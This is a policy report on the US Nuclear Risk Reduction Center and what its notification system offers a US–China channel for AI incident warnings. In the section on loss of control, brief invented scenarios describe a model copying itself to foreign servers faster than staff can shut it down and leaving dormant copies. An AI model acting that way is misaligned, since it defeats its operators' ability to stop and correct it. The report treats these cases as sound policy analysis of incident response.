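# The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a Model for AI Incident Warnings Between States

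## The center, its messages and what an AI incident warning would be

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) is an office of the US State Department that exchanges messages about weapons with other governments around the clock. Its staff tell Russia when the United States is about to launch a long-range missile, and Russia does the same. They also pass on inspection notices, data on nuclear forces and advance word of military exercises. The center opened in 1988, and the department renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021.

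In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "communication channel" for accidents and other incidents involving artificial intelligence, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The NRRC shows how two rival governments can keep a channel running for decades. How much of its example would apply to AI depends on the center's daily work and on what an AI warning would have to contain.

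### What the center does

The center occupies a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department's headquarters in Washington. In *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, Hammer (2023) described a handful of officers on duty at any given time, two backup sites, and satellite and undersea cable links to Moscow. Foreign Service officers and civil servants staff the room, with technicians in support, according to the U.S. State Department fact sheet *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The people on shift, called watch officers, check and translate each incoming message, pass it to the agencies in Washington that need it, and send out the American messages.

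The U.S. State Department's 2020 mission statement, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, lists the center's six working languages as English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian; Chinese is not among them. *H.R. 8086* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would write the center into law and require at least one linguist who can translate Mandarin and Russian to be on duty at all times. Older descriptions of where the center sits in the department may be out of date, because the department has merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, as DiNanno (2026) told senators in March.

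*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) identifies the Russian counterpart as the Defense Ministry's Treaty Compliance Directorate, so a civilian office in Washington is in daily contact with a military one in Moscow. The two sides test the line every two hours, with a person at each end.

Russia is the center's most important partner, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov count more than 50 partners and 13 agreements, which cover nuclear, conventional and chemical weapons and, since 2013, cyber incidents. The center's director gave them figures that add up to about 5,000 messages in 2022. About 2,070 of those fell under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026. Most of the others concerned conventional forces in Europe.

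Nearly all of this traffic consists of notifications, which are messages in an agreed format that one government sends another because an agreement requires or provides for them. The notice of a missile launch is among the simplest. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must tell the other at least 24 hours before it plans to launch an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The message gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no second message. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports no known disruption since the agreement took effect, and the two countries have kept exchanging these notices since New START expired.

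The sender of a launch notice knows everything in it beforehand because it is planning the launch, but a state warning of an AI incident would not have that advance knowledge.

The link also carries ad hoc messages, which either side may send though no agreement requires them. The U.S. State Department calls them "goodwill" messages. They are rare, and the best known went to Moscow on September 11, 2001.

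It is hard to establish whether any of this has made war less likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) classes hotlines and launch notices as risk reduction, meaning measures less formal than arms control that aim to lower the danger of an accidental or inadvertent nuclear war. Many of these are also confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, often not legally binding, that make one state's conduct more predictable to another. Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control, and Zhukov believe that the centers have worked, but they concede that there is "little public evidence to determine causation" and that a count of messages does not measure danger averted. The record does support the more modest claim that the messages arrive on time and in a form the other side can use.

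### Four kinds of channel

News reports tend to call any line between rival capitals a hotline. The headline of ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described the new channel as "nuclear-hotline-style", but the White House, as quoted in the article, promised only "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which could describe several quite different arrangements. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

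A hotline in the strict sense connects leaders or senior officials for use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Alberque and colleagues list 17 such lines, including one between the United States and China from 1998. A hotline has no set messages. A leader or senior official has to know something is wrong, decide to get in touch, and find someone at the other end willing to answer.

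A military telephone link connects commanders whose forces operate close to each other, so it covers a narrow range of subjects. In 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US European Command and the Russian Defense Ministry opened such a line to keep the war from spreading by mistake. The officers who use it can sort out a near collision, but nobody would expect them to explain what a software company in California has just lost.

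A notification center such as the NRRC handles routine messages in formats that negotiators agreed on long before. The main practical difference from a hotline is that the staff don't need a minister's approval for each message, because the notifications are, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe them, "in essence preauthorized". Sending routine messages every day also keeps the equipment working and the staff alert for when an important one arrives.

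Under a domestic incident-reporting system, a company reports to its own authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined both. A developer could comply fully with such rules and the foreign government with most reason to worry might still hear nothing, unless another rule required officials to send the report abroad or an official decided to do so.

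In a serious AI incident, the developer could well report to its own government, which could then notify the other state, and the two leaders could hold a call if the notification caused alarm.

### AI incidents and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behavior causes serious harm or could have caused it. Gomez and colleagues report that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether harm must actually have occurred. They read the AI Act and SB 53 as requiring actual harm in most cases. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model becomes reportable only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. That is adequate for a regulator compiling a record of accidents, but it is too late for a foreign government that might have helped prevent the harm.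 A definition used for warnings therefore has to include events that have not yet hurt anyone.

Loss of control is an AI incident in which a system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it or restore control. Some definitions set a much higher bar. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that a system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". He chose it because it confines attention to catastrophes. The report's previous edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) called it implausible that any system then on the market would qualify, though a looser definition in the EU's code of practice might cover some. Under a high bar, warnings would come late,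 because a developer would first have to be sure that control was impossible to regain. A low bar would include every agent that ignored an instruction for ten minutes, and recipients would soon stop reading the warnings closely.

Three invented cases show the range.

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an American developer's strongest model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The developer notices the theft a week later. By then no one has been harmed, but it is unclear who has the weights.

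A criminal group sets an AI agent to break into company networks in one country. The agent gets into an electricity operator's systems in another country, and the engineers who discover the intrusion mistake it for the work of a hostile state.

A developer learns that a model it was testing has copied itself to rented servers abroad, and that new copies start up as fast as its staff can shut down old ones.

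Only the third is clearly a loss of control, although the second would become one if the criminals found that they could not stop their agent. Gruetzemacher would also want to know whether the third is adversarial, meaning that the system works against the people trying to stop it, or accidental, as when many automated systems interact too fast for anyone to oversee. Cutting the connection may end an accidental case, but an adversarial system might leave dormant copies behind and start again. A government advising another on what to do would therefore need to say which kind it thought it was facing.

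### Why one government would tell another

The most urgent reason for a warning is to stop an accident from looking like an attack. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, imagine an AI system tampering with the network that controls nuclear forces, or starting a cyberattack on a military target. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government meant it. The warning can be very short, since the sender has to say only that the event was not deliberate and that the system's operators are trying to stop it. But a government that had attacked on purpose might send the same message, and a secure link proves only where a message came from, not that it is true. The recipient will therefore look for something to check it against, such as the address of a server or a visible effort to shut the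 system down.

Rules written for companies help least with military incidents. Gomez and colleagues built a test for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. The test follows the exemptions in existing law, so it excluded the one case that involved military targeting. But two rival powers would probably want to hear about military systems before any others.

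The second reason is containment. No single government can reach a system running on servers in several countries, and Gruetzemacher expects that stopping it would require either coordination or violating other states' sovereignty. A state sending this kind of warning wants the recipient to act, perhaps by taking a data center offline, so the warning needs technical detail as well as speed. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose alerting governments as soon as model weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a system, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole chain of events.

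A warning can also let the other side check its own systems. A training method or safety measure that failed in one laboratory may be about to fail in another. Gomez and Machado would issue an alert even for near misses of this sort. Such a message could wait a few days, but it would be the hardest to write frankly, because the useful part is an account of what went wrong inside a system with commercial and perhaps military value.

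Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting a stolen model would reveal to a rival that the model existed. According to Alberque and colleagues, China has declined a launch-notification agreement with the United States on grounds of operational security and intelligence gathering. A runaway AI program would be much more embarrassing to report than a planned missile test.

### Six questions for any warning arrangement

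Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that governments in nuclear risk reduction care that someone picks up the message, processes it and passes it to the right agencies, and does so quickly. These concerns are all about receiving a warning. AI incidents also raise questions about sending one, because a private company may be the first to notice trouble, or nobody may notice it.

1. Who learns of the event? The armed forces that launch a missile know about the launch. An AI developer may see that someone has taken its model and have no view of what the thief does next. Some influence campaigns, Gomez and Machado note, left no trace in any developer's systems, and came to light only through intelligence services and journalists.

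2. What obliges or permits them to report it? The agreed condition that makes an event notifiable is its trigger. The World Health Organization's rules contain a very plain one: a government must report a single case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Without a trigger, everything rests on somebody's willingness to volunteer bad news.

3. In what format does the report travel? Fixed fields are quick to translate and hard to misread. They are also difficult to draw up for events that nobody has yet seen.

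4. Who receives it, and do they understand it? A watch officer who reads launch coordinates with ease may not know which agency should get an account of a model that copies itself.

5. How fast does it arrive? A launch notice comes a day ahead of the event. An AI warning would follow the event, and might compete with the recipient's own alarms.

6. Does the line survive a political quarrel? Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on avoiding air incidents over Syria in June 2017, then soon took it up again. The NRRC's own line stayed open after Russia suspended New START in 2023, and a State Department official told Hammer that Moscow seemed to see "great value" in keeping it.

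## The 1987 agreement and what it allows the center to send

The NRRC's line to Moscow is based on an agreement of seven short articles and two protocols, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on September 15, 1987. The senators behind the idea had wanted centers that would help the two governments through a crisis, but the agreement set up a link for passing messages, with very few rules about what the messages had to be.

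### The senators' plan

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced an amendment to a defense bill that required the Pentagon to study ways of making a nuclear confrontation less likely, including "crisis control centers." According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), the Pentagon proposed four smaller steps in April 1983, including adding fax to the hotline and creating a direct link between the U.S. and Soviet militaries. President Reagan accepted all four.

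The Pentagon thought it premature to propose a US–Soviet center. It feared that Soviet officials would use one for spying and disinformation, and that a center would add a "cumbersome, extra layer" to decisions when speed mattered most. It also worried that every crisis would go to the center automatically, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse.

Nunn and Warner pressed on, and in November 1983 their working group, which included former defense secretary James Schlesinger and retired general Brent Scowcroft, called for round-the-clock centers in both capitals. Each center would have a direct line to its own country's political and military leaders. Each side would also post liaison officers at the other's center, as a first step toward staffing the centers jointly.

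Senate Resolution 329, which Nunn introduced in February 1984, listed five possible jobs for the centers. The superpowers would use them to work out procedures in advance for nuclear threats from third parties and to stay in close contact during an incident. They would also share information about groups trying to obtain nuclear material, explain military activities that the other side might misread, and hold a continuing dialogue on nuclear doctrine and forces. The committee thought negotiations might take place in such centers, and it wanted the secretary of state to run the American one.

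Some supporters soon accepted a more limited plan. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) proposed that each country staff its own center and begin with exchanges of information. Joint planning against nuclear terrorism could come later. They advised leaving disputes to diplomats and the hotline rather than using the centers to resolve them.

### Why it shrank

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to have experts explore the idea. The experts met informally for three days in 1986, and formal negotiations took three more days in 1987, going by the dates in the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The department published the text with a short official history, in which it notes that neither government intended the centers to manage crises.

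Gottemoeller and Zhukov give two explanations for the narrowing. Several American commentators suspected at the time that the Reagan administration had cut the plan down to keep Congress from influencing its negotiations with Moscow. But CIA reports on the talks, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, describe American negotiators suggesting "various roles for such centers", including notices of military exercises. According to the CIA, the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear function.

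The CIA reports deserve some weight because the agency wrote them during the talks, but they explain only part of the change. Nuclear terrorism and nuclear doctrine are nuclear subjects, so a Soviet demand to stick to nuclear matters does not explain why they were dropped. The Pentagon's 1983 objections are a likelier cause, and one of the two heads of the American delegation, Richard Perle, was an assistant secretary of defense, according to a May 1987 statement at the Reagan Library (1987). Blechman and Krepon had also found Soviet commentators unsure what the centers were for and skeptical of American motives. Joint staffing failed for a more practical reason. The centers would contain sensitive military communications equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*, and neither side could easily let the other's officers work beside it. Both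 governments were probably content with a small agreement.

The loss may also have been smaller than it looked. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that Blechman and Krepon expected most of the centers' work to be technical and to take place before any crisis, and that a 1987 National Academies study judged the centers better suited to avoiding crises than managing them.

### The agreement, article by article

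The agreement consists of a preamble and seven articles. Its purpose, stated in the preamble, is to reduce the risk of nuclear war, in particular war that results from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident".

- **Article 1.** Each side sets up a national center in its capital, under the control of its own government. It may choose which ministry hosts the center.
- **Article 2.** The two sides must use the centers for the notifications listed in Protocol I. They may change the list by agreement "as relevant new agreements are reached".
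- **Article 3.** They set up a dedicated fax link, with the technical details in Protocol II.
- **Article 4.** Each side staffs its center as it sees fit, provided that the center functions normally.
- **Article 5.** Representatives of the centers meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers are working.
- **Article 6.** Obligations under other agreements stay as they are.
- **Article 7.** The agreement takes effect on signature and has no end date. Either side may leave after giving 12 months' written notice.

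Protocol I, which covers content, lists only two compulsory notifications, both about ballistic missile launches. One comes from a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war and the other from a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The 1971 agreement also requires the parties to report certain nuclear accidents, but the negotiators left that requirement off the list.

The protocol also requires the two sides to agree on the scope and format of what they send. Article 3, the good-will clause, allows either side to send other, ad hoc messages "at its own discretion as a display of good will" and to build confidence. Article 4 makes everything sent over the link confidential unless the two sides decide otherwise.

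Protocol II is an equipment list that provides for two satellite circuits, one on the international Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Statsionar system, each able to send and receive 4,800 bits per second. The fax machines at both ends had to be of the same make and model. For security, a device at each end combined the message with random data from a 5¼-inch floppy disk, and each government delivered the key material through its embassy. Operators also had a separate text channel, called an orderwire, for coordinating before they sent anything, and a printer recorded what they typed. The American side supplied the equipment, and the Soviet side paid for its share.

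Moscow sends messages in Russian and Washington in English, so the recipient translates them. This works better for launch notices, which repeat the same few terms, than it would for an unfamiliar account of an AI system's behavior.

By the mid-1990s the two sides had agreed to replace the fax equipment with the transfer of scanned files, but the duties in Protocol I did not change.

### Its legal form

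Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The 1987 agreement took effect the day Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed it, which left no time for a Senate vote. It is therefore an executive agreement under US law, meaning that the president concluded it without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. It still binds the United States under international law.

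Executive agreements can rest on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own authority, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 106-71*. The 1987 text cites no statute, and Senate Resolution 329 had only expressed support for the idea, so the agreement most probably rests on the president's own authority. Reagan still thanked Nunn and Warner by name at the signing (Reagan Library, 1987), and the administration had reason to keep their support because Congress would be paying for the center.

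Reagan created the American center by directive in March 1988. He put it in the State Department and named Assistant Secretary of State H. Allen Holmes as its first director, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988). The State Department appointed the staff director and the Pentagon appointed the deputy. By January 2021, the center handled conventional, chemical and cyber messages as well as nuclear ones, and a White House memorandum that month added "National" to its name to reflect the wider work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the document as National Security Presidential Memorandum 34.

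### A link without many duties

Notifications of missile launches alone would have given the centers little to do. The negotiators expected other agreements to give them more work, and at the signing Reagan spoke of the role the centers could play in verifying future arms control agreements. The 1987 agreement creates the communications link, and other agreements determine what each government must report and when.

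The arrangement proved useful almost at once. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of intermediate-range missiles and required many notices about inspections and the missiles themselves. The centers began formal operations on April 1, 1988, and by the end of that year nearly all their traffic came from the new treaty. Because the centers already existed, nobody had to negotiate a separate communications system for it. According to the U.S. State Department fact sheet, the American center then took on agreements with other partners and about other weapons.

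| Center's work began | Agreement | Subject of the messages | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles and inspections | Soviet Union |
| 1991 | Vienna Document | Conventional forces and exercises | European security conference, now the OSCE |
| 1994 | Strategic exercises agreement | Heavy bomber exercises, 14 days ahead | Russia |
| 1996 | Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights | Treaty members |
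| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and related inspections | The convention's organization in The Hague |
| 2010 | Hague Code of Conduct | Space and missile launches | States that have joined the code |

Cyber notifications followed in 2013.

The European messages travel over a network that the center joined in 1991, and the chemical ones go to an international organization. Neither kind uses the Moscow link, so neither required a change to the 1987 text. The center contributed its staff and its experience in handling urgent messages.

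The duties also differ in legal force. The Senate approved the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Vienna Document and the Hague Code are political commitments that are not legally binding. In 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin simply agreed that their centers would exchange quarterly figures on strategic weapons, and the exchange ran for fifteen years. The center also handled notices about Open Skies test flights for several years before that treaty took effect in 2002. To send a message, the watch officers need an agreed format and a government's decision to send it, whether or not the Senate voted on the underlying commitment.

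A drawback of the separation is that an agreement's notifications can end when the agreement does, leaving a working line with fewer messages to carry. The INF Treaty's messages had stopped by 2020, according to figures the center's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

### Separate links for Ukraine and Kazakhstan

The breakup of the Soviet Union left strategic nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. In May 1992 the first three joined START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which required them to send notifications. The 1987 agreement had linked Washington only with Moscow, so the United States made separate agreements with the three countries, and the center ran a similar link to each.

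Some of these links have outlasted the treaties that first required them. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, yet in August 2021 it signed a new agreement on a secure link with Washington. According to the catalog record for the State Department's *Nonproliferation* (2021), the parties are the State Department and a Ukrainian government communications service, and the agreement took effect the day they signed it. *Ukraine and U.S. Agree to Establish Secure Communication Line*, from Ukrainian News, gives the agreement's purpose as exchanging information to build confidence and strengthen international security, a purpose broad enough to cover almost any subject.

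Kazakhstan and the United States moved their link to an encrypted internet connection in 2011. The Kazinform report *US Assistant Secretary of State to pay a visit to Kazakhstan* later said an American official would travel to Astana to sign a new agreement with the Kazakh Defense Ministry.

The Ukrainian agreement is the more useful precedent for AI. It shows that two agencies can set up a link without Senate approval or a nuclear treaty to implement, and that the foreign partner does not have to be a defense ministry.

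### Sending Moscow an AI warning

The United States could already use the Moscow link to warn of an AI incident without amending the agreement. The good-will clause does not limit the subject of messages, and no treaty required the American message of September 11, 2001. If a model had escaped an American developer's control and was breaking into Russian networks, the State Department could send a message that the attack was not deliberate and include whatever technical details it chose to share.

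Such a message would have no prearranged form, and watch officers could not send it on their own authority. The 2001 message went out on the orders of Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage, and an AI warning would also need a senior official willing to approve it and someone who understood the system well enough to draft it. News of trouble with one's own system plausibly fits the clause as a display of good will, but a complaint that a Russian system has attacked an American power company fits less easily. In an emergency, though, neither side would be likely to argue over the wording.

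The confidentiality rule could matter more. Suppose Russia used the link to tell the United States which rented servers a runaway model was using, and some of them were in Singapore. Read literally, Protocol I would require Russia's agreement before American officials passed that message to the Singaporean government or to the company that owned the servers. The two sides could give such permission in advance, but the 1987 text does not. The text also does not require the recipient to answer a good-will message or act on it.

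Creating a duty to warn would take more work. The two governments would have to agree on a trigger, a deadline and the minimum contents of a report. They would then add the new notification to the list under Article 2 of the agreement and settle its format under Protocol I. A single executive agreement or political commitment could do all of this without a Senate vote. Congress would keep some influence through hearings and the State Department's budget, as the Congressional Research Service notes it does over nonbinding commitments generally.

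The trigger for a notification would be the hardest part to draft. A government cannot report a loss of control at a private company until it learns of the incident, so either the deadline would have to run from that moment or each country would need a law requiring developers to report quickly. Under the first option, officials who preferred not to know could put off asking. A trigger that excluded military systems would be easier to negotiate but would miss the incidents most likely to look like an attack.

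Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a special crisis notification for the five recognized nuclear powers, which the receiving system would immediately flag as unusual. As an intermediate option, Washington and Moscow could agree on a similar form for AI incidents and leave its use voluntary. Watch officers would then have a form to fill in and translate, but a government could still hide an incident.

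On the American side, a president could probably assign AI incident warnings to the center by directive. The bill to write the center into law, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would not prevent this. It ties the center's main duty to notifications that arms control and confidence-building agreements require, but it also lets the under secretary in charge assign other duties.

### Why China is outside it

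None of this binds China, which is not one of the 1987 agreement's two parties. No article lets a third country join, so China would need its own agreement, as Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus did even though they had been part of the Soviet Union.

Those three countries also had treaty notifications to send as soon as their links opened. China has resisted comparable duties toward the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports that China has declined to join nuclear talks, saying its arsenal is smaller than the American and Russian ones. China also reportedly gave Washington little notice of a submarine missile test in July 2026. The five nuclear powers had not agreed by May to American proposals for launch notices and crisis communication among them.

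China does accept notification duties in other settings. It has a missile launch notification agreement with Russia, and under border agreements from 1996 and 1997 it exchanges military information with Russia and three Central Asian states. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found that Russia uses its risk reduction center for the border notifications, but they could not tell whether China had a comparable office. They describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to sending routine messages without constant oversight by senior officials. That would be a problem for any center whose staff are supposed to send notifications without asking for approval first.

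In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which may give Washington an occasion to raise the matter. An agreement on a US–China link, modeled on the Ukrainian one, could take effect the day the two sides signed it. They would still have to agree separately on which AI incidents each must report.

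## New START: daily notifications and the end of the treaty

For twelve years, most of the messages between Washington and Moscow were sent under New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The treaty took effect in February 2011. By the end of that year, the two centers had exchanged more than 1,800 notifications under it, according to the U.S. State Department, on subjects such as bomber flights, inspections and the scrapping of old missiles. The total eventually passed 25,000, and handling the notifications became routine office work on both sides. They stopped in 2023, well before the treaty ended.

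### A launch notice on its way to Moscow

Suppose the US Air Force plans to test an intercontinental missile on a Wednesday morning. The 1988 launch agreement requires 24 hours' notice, so Washington has to send the notification by Tuesday morning. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, a web page archived in 2012, describes how the center handles outgoing notifications. For this launch, the procedure would be roughly as follows.

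1. The agency responsible for the event, here most likely the Defense Department, drafts the notification. It fills in the agreed format and sends the draft to the center, usually electronically.
2. A watch officer proofreads the draft and checks that it uses the right format and meets the agreement's requirements.
3. Other members of the center's staff review it.
4. The center transmits it in English, within a time window that the agreement or the drafting agency has set.
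5. The Russian Defense Ministry's directorate receives it, translates it into Russian and passes it on, presumably to the officers who run Russia's early warning system among others.

Written manuals cover each step, and the center's support staff revise them with other agencies when American requirements or international practices change. The watch officers check the form of a message but rely on the drafting agency for the facts, since they have no way of knowing where a missile will land. The same division of labor would suit an AI warning, because the watch officers would not need to investigate a model's behavior. But some agency would have to know the facts and be ready to draft the warning at any hour.

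No one in this sequence has to decide whether telling Russia is a good idea, because the two governments decided that when they negotiated the agreement. They also settled which launches require notice, what the message contains and how early it must be sent.

This saves senior officials time and probably also keeps politics out of the message. When a warning is optional, the official who approves it has to think about how it will look, and the recipient has to wonder why it was sent. A notice sent in the same words before every launch doesn't raise those questions.

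Every item a treaty requires has standard wording and a fixed place on the page, so a drafter doesn't have to write each notification from scratch. According to *NRRC Watch Center*, computers could already translate some notifications automatically.

By contrast, Washington and Beijing have no agreement on launch notices. When China tested a submarine missile in July 2026, the State Department complained that Beijing's message came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium reported. In August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches in a *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which Norway's mission in Geneva published. They said a notice should include the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Washington and Moscow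 settled nearly all of this in 1988. Without a similar agreement, the United States and China argued over whether the warning was good enough, and the same could easily happen with a first warning about an AI incident.

### Messages from Moscow

Incoming messages are more work for the watch officers. They sort the messages by urgency, then translate each one into English and distribute it through the State Department's message system and interagency networks. In 2022 the center received about 3,460 messages from all its partners, or between nine and ten a day.

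When a message cannot wait for a written translation, the watch officer telephones the military and intelligence agencies that need the information, on a secure line if necessary, and prepares the written version afterward.

An AI warning from abroad would almost certainly start with such a call. The center already has the procedure, but it would need to add people to its call list. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an obvious candidate because it is the US government's main technical contact with the companies that develop the most advanced models. CAISI would need someone on call at night, as military watch centers do.

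### The people on shift

The center divides the day into three eight-hour shifts. Watch officers run the systems that process and store messages, and communications specialists operate the terminals for the links. The specialists come from the State Department's information technology bureau and work under a Foreign Service branch chief. The support staff have written much of the center's translation and database software.

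According to *NRRC Watch Center*, a treaty requires the center to have a watch officer qualified in Russian on duty at all times. The 1987 agreement leaves staffing to each government, so the requirement probably comes from a later treaty. It also makes practical sense, because most of the foreign-language messages at the time were in Russian and many were urgent.

The 2012 fact sheet lists a staff director but no deputy from the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether that original post still exists. The center's staff also advise on communications in negotiations and meet regularly with their Russian counterparts to resolve problems. As a result, some of the people who help design a notification system have used one themselves, including at night.

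The two sides test the line every two hours. Hammer described the messages that appear on the center's monitors during these tests as a mix of Russian and uneven English. Because a person has to take part, each test also confirms that somebody is awake at the other end.

### Mandarin and H.R. 8086

The center works in the six official languages of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members send a large share of its messages. It has had no regular exchange with China, so it has not needed Mandarin.

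H.R. 8086 would change that by writing the center into law. Bill Keating, a Democrat, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on March 25, 2026. Without such a law, a later president could presumably close the center or cut it back.

The bill requires a linguist on every shift who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and is proficient in "technical arms control matters". On a natural reading, this means one person with all three skills. The bill does not require any knowledge of AI. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts, so the center would need at least five such linguists, and more to cover vacations and illness. Few people have all three skills, so the center might find it easier to put two linguists on each shift.

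Two other provisions could matter for AI. The center would have to set up a protocol for working with other agencies, including liaison roles that could naturally be used to bring in technical specialists. It would also give foreign governments technical help with their communication systems for arms control and other confidence-building agreements. China would be unlikely to accept American equipment on a sensitive line, but it might accept a briefing on how the message formats and staff shifts work.

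The bill has not become law. House leaders referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee on the day it was introduced, and on November 19 the Congressional Research Service still described what it "would codify". If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Machine translation could reduce the need for linguists. A State Department official told Hammer in 2023 that the center was experimenting with it in case it needed more languages than it could staff around the clock. Machine translation works well for formatted notices, and it has improved so much since 2023 that it could probably handle a free-form account of an AI incident too. A human translator would still be valuable because someone may have to call Beijing back to ask what a sentence means. The center would also want to be sure that the incident had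 not affected its translation system.

The bill would have the center report directly to the under secretary for arms control and international security. The center was for years part of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The department renamed that bureau in November 2023 and dissolved it in July 2025, so the center is most likely now part of the merged arms control and nonproliferation bureau. Reporting directly to the under secretary would give it some protection from the next reorganization.

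Money may be a more immediate problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, a 2026 analysis of New START's expiry, warns that funding cuts at the State Department and other agencies have reduced the capacity to carry out a follow-on agreement. It is unclear whether the cuts have affected the watch officers.

### Six years of traffic

Jody Daniel, the center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its message figures for 2017 to 2022. The table counts sent and received messages together and leaves out a small number of cyber messages.

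| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 |
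| Hague Code of Conduct | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |
| Other | 38 | 49 | 31 | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 6,258 | 6,237 | 6,560 | 5,056 | 4,168 | 4,976 |

"Other" covers the INF Treaty, two treaties on nuclear testing, and service messages, such as those about maintenance. The 1988 launch agreement is not listed separately, so the center probably counted launch notices under New START.

Some of the decline was political. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Leaving Open Skies affected the center more, because that treaty had produced about a thousand messages in a busy year. Officials told Hammer that the pandemic also reduced communication with Russia for a time, which is consistent with the dip in New START messages in 2020 and 2021.

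In 2022 the center received 1,561 messages under the Vienna Document and sent only 36, because the United States was one of dozens of countries reporting to one another. New START traffic was much more even, though the United States sent more messages than Russia in each of the six years. In 2019 it sent 1,514 and received 854. Each side reported its own launches, flights and changes to its forces, so the side with more to report sent more, and the gap does not mean that Russia was withholding notifications.

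The figures exclude the line tests, which confirm that the Moscow link is working. The tests run every two hours, or about 4,400 times a year, more than twice the number of New START messages in 2022. They were the most common type of message on the link even when the treaty was working.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain that such counts cannot measure safety because nuclear use has been extremely rare and the risk depends heavily on what leaders perceive and intend, points they take from a 2023 National Academies report. They argue that the message figures are better evidence of how predictable, reliable and timely the centers are. They also suggest measuring how quickly the center translates routine messages and gets them to other agencies. These times would be a better test than volume, and an AI channel could record them from its first day. But even very fast delivery would not show that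 a channel reduces risk, because its effect on risk depends on "who reads the messages and how they react".

A count of AI warnings would be harder to interpret than a count of missile notifications. A year without warnings might mean that nothing had gone wrong or that a government had not reported an incident. The United States has other ways to follow Russia's missiles, and Gottemoeller told Hammer that it does not "depend on notifications alone". Neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable way to monitor what happens inside the other's AI laboratories.

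### War, suspension and expiry

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and President Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on what he called a "special duty regime". The United States did not raise its alert level and postponed an intercontinental missile test to avoid a misunderstanding.

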